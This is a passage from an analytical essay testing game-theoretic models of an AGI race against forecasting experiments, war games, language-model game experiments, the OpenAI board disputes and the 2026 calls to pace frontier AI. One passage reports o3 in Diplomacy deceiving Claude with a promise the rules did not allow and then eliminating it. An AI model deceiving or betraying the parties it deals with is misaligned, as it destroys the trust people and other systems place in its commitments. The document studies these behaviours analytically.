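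The drug case had no second party to negotiate with, so Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, left it out. He added three disputes of the kinds about which game theorists had published predictions. The table shows how often each group picked the actual decision:

| Dispute | Random guess | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
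|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
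| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

Game theorists made their most accurate predictions about the only conflict between states. In 1975, Syria was reducing the Euphrates' flow into Iraq by filling a reservoir behind a new dam. Both countries massed troops on the border, and Saudi Arabia called them together to mediate. Six of the eight game theorists correctly predicted that Syria would release more water, but so did half of the students and nine of the ten role-playing groups.

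Taking each group's most common answer widened the gap. The role-players' answer was right for seven of the eight disputes, and the game theorists' for three. Green had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected each group to be, and their median estimates were higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-players (40%).

A third method, working systematically from similar past conflicts, was between the other two in accuracy. People who used it in Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, were right 45% of the time.

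### Was it a fair test?

Of the 558 game theorists Green first approached, fewer than 4% made any forecasts. Those who did were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each dispute. Forecasters who took longer or had more experience did no better, so more effort or expertise might not have helped.

A more serious objection is that the game theorists may not have used game theory. Green asked them how they had reached their answers, and five economics students rated how far each reply applied the theory. The average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Green concedes that he found no sign of anyone building a formal model, so his results may not show how well game theory itself predicts.

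Others objected to the choice of disputes. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". In his view, people behave like the theory's self-interested players in anonymous markets, but quite differently when they deal with each other face to face. If he is right, the theory is poorly suited to a struggle between a handful of governments and laboratories whose leaders know each other. But economists who studied price competition among makers of electrical generators thought game theory forecasts best when there are few competitors who know each other well and meet repeatedly.

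Eight disputes is also a small sample for judging the role-players' success, and in most cases the researchers drew up the list of possible decisions after the dispute was over. Much of the role-playing data came from J. Scott Armstrong, who recommended the method to forecasters. Role-playing also gives a forecast without an explanation, so a government can't use it to work out which payoff it would have to change to get a different result.

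Still, the most likely reason the game theorists failed is that they had to solve the games without knowing the payoffs. A game theorist who reads a short account of a pay dispute has to guess how much the nurses would mind losing a week's wages, or how angry they are that their colleagues got a bigger rise. Role-players don't have to put a number on the anger, because they start to feel it themselves. Every model of the AGI race has the same problem, because it needs a number for how much a government would mind losing, and nobody has a reliable way to get one.

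### The 90% claim

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has forecast political decisions for governments and companies since the 1980s. His work is the best-known attempt to use game theory for prediction. For each faction with a stake in an issue, he asks experts to estimate where its preferred outcome falls on a scale from 0 to 100, how much influence it has, and how much it cares about the issue compared with other issues, which he calls salience.

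Suppose the members of a joint AGI laboratory disagree about what share of its computing power should go to safety research. The figures are invented:

| Faction | Share it wants | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | 90 | 3 | 1.0 | 3 |

The total weight is 8, and neither A nor C has more than half of it, so B holds the middle position and a first forecast is that the laboratory will settle on 40. The model then simulates bargaining. Each faction works out whether it would gain by challenging each of the others, given who would support it, and factions that expect to lose a confrontation move towards their opponents. This repeats until further rounds would change little.

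Supporters often say the forecasts are right about 90% of the time. The figure comes from the Central Intelligence Agency, which began using a version of the model in the early 1980s. Stanley Feder, who worked on the model there, published the figure in 1995, but he gave the same figure for the agency's conventional analyses. He considered the model more precise, writing that both methods usually hit the target but the model hit the bull's eye twice as often.

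Outsiders cannot easily check this record. Many of the forecasts were for private clients or intelligence agencies, so there is no complete public list of successes and failures. The published descriptions of the model also leave some calculations unclear. Jason Scholz and two colleagues, who published a reconstruction of an early version in 2011, had to work some of these out themselves.

The best independent evidence comes from the European Union. In a project published in 2006, political scientists collected experts' estimates of what each government wanted on well over a hundred disputed points of EU law, and compared the predictions of several models with the laws that passed. An average of the governments' positions, weighted by power and salience, predicted the outcomes at least as well as models that simulated the bargaining. Calculating that average takes only simple arithmetic,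 and in the example above it is 47.5.

Much of the success of such forecasts may therefore come from the experts' estimates. The method would still have some use, since it forces experts to say who matters and what each faction wants. But rivals for AGI have reason to hide those facts. An average also makes sense only when a compromise is possible, and the three factions can't compromise on which of them holds a decisive strategic advantage.

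### Which parties form a government?

Theories of alliances are easier to test because parliaments provide hundreds of cases. When no party wins a majority in an election, each party's seat count is public, and a group of parties usually forms a cabinet within weeks or months.

Predicting which parties will govern together is difficult. Seven parties can form 127 different cabinets (2⁷ − 1), so a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. In 2001, Lanny Martin and Randolph Stevenson analysed about 220 cabinets in 14 democracies. They estimated how the features of each possible coalition affected its chances of forming. Coalitions with no unnecessary members formed more often, as Riker expected. So did coalitions of parties with similar ideologies, and ones that were already in office. Yet even with all these features and others, their model predicted the actual cabinet less than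 half the time.

That is far better than chance, but Riker's principle alone would do much worse. About a third of the cabinets in western Europe since the Second World War have been minority governments, which hold too few seats to win a vote without outside help. Others have included more parties than they needed for a majority.

Gamson's assumption about how allies divide the prize has done better. Since the 1970s, researchers have repeatedly found that parties in a coalition get ministries in close proportion to the seats they contribute. But his prediction that the weakest winning coalition will form often fails.

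Coalitions are also much easier to predict in parliaments than in a struggle for AGI. The parties' strengths are public, a constitution defines what counts as winning, and a party left out of one government can hope to join the next. If political scientists predict the winning coalition less than half the time under those conditions, a confident forecast of which states and companies will ally over AGI needs very good evidence.

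### People in an AI race

Game theorists have also begun to test their models of the AI race itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report an experiment in which 340 people recruited online completed a race in pairs, each playing a company developing a new technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

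Players also earned more in each round by choosing Unsafe. They got 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100, which went to whoever was ahead at the end, or was split if the players were tied.

At the end of the race, only the winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. A player's risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30% risk.

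If each player had to pick one option and stick to it, these would be the expected payoffs over nine rounds, the average length:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe is dominant, and the two players do slightly better if both choose it. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt.

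But the players could switch in any round, which greatly changes the incentives. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize instead of half. If the rival doesn't respond, that one round raises the expected payoff over nine rounds from 59 to about 103 when the maximum risk is 60%, and to about 99 when it is 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they would play, but these attitudes made no significant difference. The researchers added the 10% version only after seeing these results, and people chose Unsafe somewhat more often in that version.

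The theory had predicted a much sharper drop in Unsafe choices as risk rose. Fernández Domingos and Han use an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. Players can always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with either one and then copy the rival's last move. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, calculate that with the model's standard settings, players would choose Unsafe 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Real players chose Unsafe no less often at 90% than at 60%. The model resembles their behaviour only with settings that make players much less inclined to copy success and more likely to switch strategy at random. The researchers chose those settings to fit the data, so the resemblance is not a successful prediction.

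A rival's last move did predict people's choices. By one of the study's estimates, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. The response to rivals fits how the repeated games described earlier are supposed to work, with each side answering the other's defection, and it suggests that one faction's decision to speed up could easily spread.

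The evidence for the claim in the study's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than those who were ahead. That result is barely significant by the usual statistical standard, and is not significant if the players' first moves are excluded. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is reversed, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han present these analyses, which they did not plan in advance, as exploratory.

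The experiment also leaves out the central danger in models of AGI, a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had cut corners and won, so the results don't show whether a shared danger would discourage people from cutting corners.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues put language models into the same game in August 2026. A comparison with people matters because governments and companies may increasingly ask such models for strategic advice, and because it would be much cheaper to simulate a crisis with models than with people. Seven models played two-company races against copies of themselves. The table shows how often players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds:

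| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but individual people ranged from almost always Safe to almost always Unsafe, while most of the models stayed within a narrow range. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players. Every classified race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into one of three.

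The models also responded differently to danger. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%, Gemini 3 Flash cut its Unsafe choices from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15%. Claude Opus 5 shifted most clearly, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk. Its average of one third suggests that it rarely chose Unsafe at 60% either. According to the table of expected payoffs, this is the best policy for two players who are sure to make the same choice, as two copies of one model usually do. It might do badly against a rival that played a single Unsafe round to gain an advantage.

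A few words in the instructions could affect the models' choices more than the game itself. Pham and colleagues told some models how willing their company's executive was to take risks, on a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' attitudes to risk, measured before the game, had almost no connection with how they played. Anyone who uses language models to simulate a struggle between governments could therefore get almost any level of recklessness by describing the leaders differently.

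It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is small, older and not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Newer and larger models would probably do much better. Even so, a model that makes sensible-looking moves may not be reasoning about the game at all, and its behaviour might not carry over to a real decision.

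This game has no alliances, because each company can only choose its own speed, but the board game Diplomacy depends almost entirely on them. Seven European powers negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and their promises are not binding. In 2025, Alex Duffy of the media company Every had leading language models play it against each other. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to victory when OpenAI's o3 organised a secret coalition against it. o3 persuaded Gemini's ally, Claude Opus 4, to join by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. The coalition stopped Gemini, and o3 then eliminated Claude and won the game.

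Claude helped to remove the strongest player without considering who could remove Claude next, which is a mistake according to the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin. A single game can't show how often language models would make this mistake, and the models that played are now more than a year old. They were also probably trained on a lot of writing about Diplomacy, a game famous for betrayal, so some of the plotting may be imitation.

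### Playing out the whole struggle

War games add the missing elements by having people play governments and companies that can spy, bargain, ally and fight. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about the development of what its designers call radically transformative AI. Teams play the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what the game's three main facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

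Alliances usually followed national borders, with American companies siding with the American government and Chinese companies with China's. Theories based only on strength, such as Riker's or Gamson's, would not predict this, because in them a company can join whichever side offers it more. But a government has power over the companies in its territory that a foreign partner lacks, including the power to take them over.

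Several of the models' gloomier predictions came true in the games. Companies competed with one another and often neglected safety internally while telling governments it was a priority. Theft of AI models or the methods behind them was among the most common events. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI, as the theory of commitment problems predicts. Companies usually cooperated only when a government forced them to. Even after players agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

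The games also often had no single winner, contrary to a central assumption of most race models, because several teams reached transformative AI at about the same time. Supply-chain disruptions slowed progress without stopping it, which casts some doubt on plans that rely on controlling chips alone.

Good endings almost always required competitors to coordinate. The facilitators came to believe that the most important agreement was one guaranteeing the survival and autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. With such a guarantee, they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory. In the models' terms, the guarantee reduces the winner's advantage and gives the losing side less reason to fight. The players could make such a guarantee hold until the end of the session, but a real one would have to last much longer.

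Green's results give some reason to trust role-play as a forecasting method, since students acting out a dispute forecast it better than experts did. But his role-players worked from descriptions of real events, and he could check their decisions against what happened. Intelligence Rising's designers had to decide how fast AI would advance and what it would be able to do. If the rules let several teams progress at similar speeds, a close finish reflects those rules more than how a real race would go.

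The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players may have arrived expecting a crisis. Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and playing the leader of China convincingly is presumably harder still. The findings are the facilitators' recollections, gathered through structured questioning, and most are described as happening "often" or "typically", without a count.

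For these reasons, the share of war games that end in war is not an estimate of the chance of war. The games are more useful for finding moves that a modeller left out. If players in session after session steal the leader's AI, a model in which a lead can only grow is missing something important. Designers could also use the games as experiments by changing one rule at a time and comparing many sessions. For example, they could give half of the groups a reliable way to inspect each other's laboratories and see whether their agreements lasted longer. This would not show what real governments would do, but it would test whether better inspection makes a pause easier to keep among people who have every opportunity to cheat.

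## Do the models explain real struggles over AI?

Players in a war game know that the session will end and that no real company or country is at stake. Two real struggles over advanced AI have enough of a public record to compare with the models. One is the fight for control of OpenAI in 2017 and again in 2023, which later lawsuits documented in unusual detail. The other is the argument about slowing AI development that began among laboratories and governments in the autumn of 2026.

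Once a dispute has ended, an analyst can nearly always find payoffs that make the outcome look inevitable, and could have done the same for a different outcome. Testing a model therefore requires writing down the payoffs and the prediction in advance. All the comparisons below were made after the event, so a good fit shows only that a model can describe what happened.

### The founders' quarrel

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and its founders included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. By 2017 these four had concluded that AGI would cost more than donations could cover. They discussed setting up a company but could not agree on who would control it.

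Their emails later became court evidence. In September 2017, Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 or more. But under his plan, all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new member. Any two directors could therefore block an appointment, so Musk's four appointees could have stopped the board from growing and kept him in control.

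Sutskever replied that he and Brockman feared Musk would keep absolute control once the company made real progress towards AGI, even if he didn't intend to now. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described. Sutskever also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit arm the following year and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

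Musk says he trusted a promise that others broke. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports his claim that Altman and Brockman manipulated him into giving $38 million. OpenAI argued that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company in 2017 on condition that he control it, and left when the others refused, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. FOX 7 Austin's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* reports that Altman testified he believed Musk wanted complete control, while Musk's lawyers called Altman dishonest.

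The most damaging evidence against OpenAI was an entry in Brockman's journal from November 2017. In it, he acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to the nonprofit if it planned to become a benefit corporation a few months later. If Musk's account is right, his partners had private information about their intentions while he still relied on what they told him.

After three weeks of testimony in the 2026 trial, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial therefore did not settle who had betrayed whom. Cooperative game theory assumes that an outside party can enforce agreements. The founders had such an enforcer in the court, but it would help only a party that sued in time.

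### Four votes out of six

In November 2023, a six-member nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI's business. On 17 November, Sutskever and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin fits this vote surprisingly well. Suppose each director has one vote, removing anyone takes a majority, and everyone would rather share power with fewer people:

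| Directors on the board | Votes needed | Is the group self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes, because neither can outvote the other |
| 3 | 2 | No, because two can remove the third and then be safe |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, because any three that took over would then break up |
| 5 | 3 | No, because four can remove the fifth and then be safe |
| 6 | 4 | No, because four can remove the other two and then be safe |

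A board of six should therefore shrink to four, as OpenAI's did. But the model allows any of the 15 possible groups of four, and it assumes a motive the directors denied having. The three independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, and they said they acted because they could not trust what Altman told them.

The timing also fits the logic of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it can still win. Three directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. If two allies of Altman had joined, the board would have had eight members, and four votes would no longer have been a majority. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

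The model implies that the four should then have stayed allied, since no three of them could safely remove the fourth, but their control lasted five days.

### Who held the real power?

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to choose its chief executive, but most of the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave. The company also depended on computing power from Microsoft, which had no seat on the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then to anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men.

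Microsoft's offer made the threat much easier to organise. Suppose staying at OpenAI under new management is worth 60 to an employee if most colleagues stay and 20 if most leave. If the best alternative elsewhere is worth 25, the employee should leave only if the chance that most others will leave is above 87.5%. A Microsoft job worth 50 lowers that cutoff to 25%. A letter with hundreds of names could easily convince people that the chance was higher. Employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

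Sutskever signed the letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Even after he changed sides, the other three of the four remaining directors had enough votes to refuse. They gave in because they could not hold the company together, even if they kept their seats.

Even that explanation depends on the directors' payoffs. They had a duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and according to Sutskever's deposition, Toner argued that letting the company collapse could be consistent with that mission. A board that firmly believed this could have ignored the threat. But with Microsoft's offer open, a collapse would have sent many of OpenAI's researchers to a company that no nonprofit controlled. The board also discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival laboratory, but the merger did not happen.

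Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board. D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new members, and the other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left. The staff and Microsoft could choose the chief executive, but they still had to bargain over who would supervise him.

### What secrecy cost the board

Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Secrecy let the directors surprise Altman but kept them from learning how others would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

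Afterwards, the directors still withheld their evidence. Employees could reasonably infer that it was weak, as they would in models where anyone with strong evidence discloses it. But a board with strong evidence might also have kept quiet. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of the evidence had come from Mira Murati, the executive they had just made interim chief. Most employees could not tell whether the case was weak or the board could not disclose it.

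Toner gave her reasons in a 2024 podcast interview. She said Altman had misinformed the board about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said employees had been afraid to oppose him and had believed the company would collapse if he did not return. A law firm hired by the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman said he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, but that he should have handled the matter with more grace.

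### The call to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the need for coordination. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

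On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed evaluators inside each laboratory, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could do only the first alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk, who now ran the rival laboratory xAI, wrote only "Dario is right."

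The governments were less willing. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Later that month, the two countries still agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

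On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, he wants a 60- to 90-day wait before a laboratory can use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Eleven weeks after the first essay, there were still no new laws.

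### Which statements cost something?

One can separate cheap talk from costly signals by asking what a faction gave up to take each step, and whether a faction that only wanted to win would have taken it too.

| Statement or action | Cost | Would a faction that only wanted to win do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's endorsement | None | Yes |
| Admitting evaluators | Less secrecy | Probably not, if it had much to hide |
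| Anthropic's training delay | Part of its lead | Perhaps, to protect its models from theft |
| White House Accord | Auditors and paperwork | Probably, since the pledges are about oversight, not speed |
| US-China incident channel | Very little | Yes, to avoid a conflict by mistake |

The training delay is the hardest to judge. Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls this very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, and might be half of a lead over OpenAI.

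Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the company kept shipping products. It also notes that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, which it said was to protect the model from thieves. A company with no interest in pacing might delay for that reason. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which makes the claim of a delay more credible there than in an essay, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something.

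Other steps are harder to explain as self-protection. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Those employees would know if the transfers were a pretence. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait four to six times as long, which gives a rough idea of how much longer he would wait if his competitors had to do the same.

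The Accord could gain some force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet those deadlines. But Gan found that safety audits alone do not slow a race, so the companies could keep every promise in the Accord and still develop AI as fast as before.

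Talks between the American and Chinese governments may be useful even when either side could easily lie. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Suppose such agents enter an American power company's network, and Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that China sent them on purpose. If Beijing would call it an accident in either case, its denial would not change Washington's estimate. If Beijing also shuts the agents down, which it would always do after an accident but only one time in ten during an attack, the estimate falls to about 2%. Talks would therefore work best if the two sides agreed in advance on what proof to offer. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*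 (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they had not even made clear what would count as an incident.

Their costly actions were still competitive. On 16 November, the United States announced new licensing rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rules took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and that China threatened countermeasures. At the meeting, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

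### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

The laboratories' leaders say they want to slow down together and fear doing so alone. Players in a stag hunt would say this, but so would players in a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, mutual restraint is better for everyone than a mutual race, so both kinds of player would welcome a law that bound everyone.

A laboratory that was sure its rival was holding back would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it would hold back too. Restraint in a stag hunt could therefore be sustained if evaluators could reliably confirm that every laboratory had slowed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the laboratories would also need to fear a penalty for racing.

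Anthropic's delay could provide some evidence. If evaluators confirmed it, the race would look more like a stag hunt if rivals then slowed too, and more like a prisoner's dilemma if they sped up to take the lead. Neither reaction would be conclusive, because a rival might slow down after a security problem of its own or speed up because it had obtained more chips. Researchers would need to watch several such episodes and ask each laboratory beforehand what it planned to do.

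David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, offers another, less flattering explanation. He calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation better than start-ups can. If he is right, the leading companies might support a law even if they thought the danger was small. His argument is stronger for audits than for the proposed waiting period, which would mainly delay the companies that build frontier models.

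The case for restraint by the United States or China depends largely on whether it would change what the other does. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei's position makes sense if China would exploit a pause, and Lifland's if there is a reasonable chance that China would respond in kind. The September agreement doesn't show how China would respond, since neither government has yet held back and waited for the other's reaction.

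They might also refuse to slow down because they see less danger than the laboratories do. VOA quotes Trump calling the technology "almost completely good", though he added that it needs watching. For a president who believed that, racing could well be the dominant strategy.

### What the models got right and what they missed

The theory of commitment problems best explains the 2017 dispute. It accounts for the weakness in Musk's offer from the voting rules alone, without guessing about his character, and two of the people involved raised the same objection at the time. The race models also correctly predicted that laboratories would do less on their own than they would accept under a common rule, but anyone familiar with competitive businesses could have predicted this without a model.

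The models allowed several other events without predicting them. Four directors could remove two others, but many other groups of four could have done the same, so the model didn't predict which group would act. In the example above, it was an equilibrium for all the staff to stay and also for nearly all of them to threaten to leave. A stag hunt can switch quickly from racing to restraint, but it doesn't explain why rival laboratory heads would endorse pacing on one Saturday in September rather than a year earlier.

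The models failed most clearly in their choice of players. A model of OpenAI's board would have left out the employees and Microsoft, who decided the outcome. A model that treated the United States as a single player would have left out the 2026 conflict between American laboratories asking for limits and a president who opposed them. Employees could matter again. Ya Libnan reports that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think it is no longer safe to release the strongest AI models they have built, and that some want to stop training new ones. In 2023, OpenAI's employees brought back their chief executive by threatening to leave. Employees could use the same threat to slow a laboratory down, but only if they had somewhere to go that was not racing too.

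## What can such models not tell us?

Adding the staff and Microsoft as players could correct a model of the OpenAI dispute that omits them. Other gaps are harder to fill, either because nobody can measure what is missing or because game theory allows several outcomes even when every fact is known.

### Payoffs that nobody can measure

Such models cannot be used to determine how much worse the American or Chinese government thinks a catastrophe would be than defeat. Economists usually infer what people value from their choices, but no government has yet had to choose between a large risk of losing control of AGI and a large risk of losing the race for it. Once one does, it will be too late to predict its choice. Asking officials would not settle the matter, because a government might exaggerate its fear of catastrophe to win a rival's trust, or hide that fear to seem ready to race.

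Small differences in payoffs can change the prediction completely. In the first race table, an analyst who knew only that C was between 3 and 9 could not rule out any of the three games.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each faction gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, but racing remains dominant. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because AGI may bring less power than its supporters expect, and conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

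That conclusion depends on a tie. If the rival holds back, a faction now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the faction gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it never leaves the faction worse off than holding back and sometimes leaves it better off. If racing alone were worth 3.1, racing would be strictly dominant again, and at 2.9 the game would be a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons for lowering the payoff from racing alone, but no argument of this kind could show that it is 2.9 rather than 3.1.

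Many modellers publish cutoffs, which can make exact payoffs unnecessary. A cutoff might show how bad a catastrophe would have to be before restraint made sense. This works well when every plausible estimate falls on the same side of the cutoff, but informed people's estimates for AGI fall on both sides.

### Too many equilibria

Even a model with exact payoffs may not give a single prediction. The best-known reason is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. When players repeat a game without a known end and care enough about later rounds, almost any average payoffs they could achieve together can result from an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure if the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a general version in 1986.

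The grim trigger makes this possible. Suppose A and B again get 3 each per round if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a faction that races alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. They follow some pattern, and any departure from it sets off the trigger. The last column shows the discount factor that each needs for the pattern to last:

| Pattern | A's average | B's average | Discount factor needed |
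|---|---|---|---|
| Both always race | 1 | 1 | Any |
| They take turns racing alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Both always hold back | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| A races every other round, B never does | 4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

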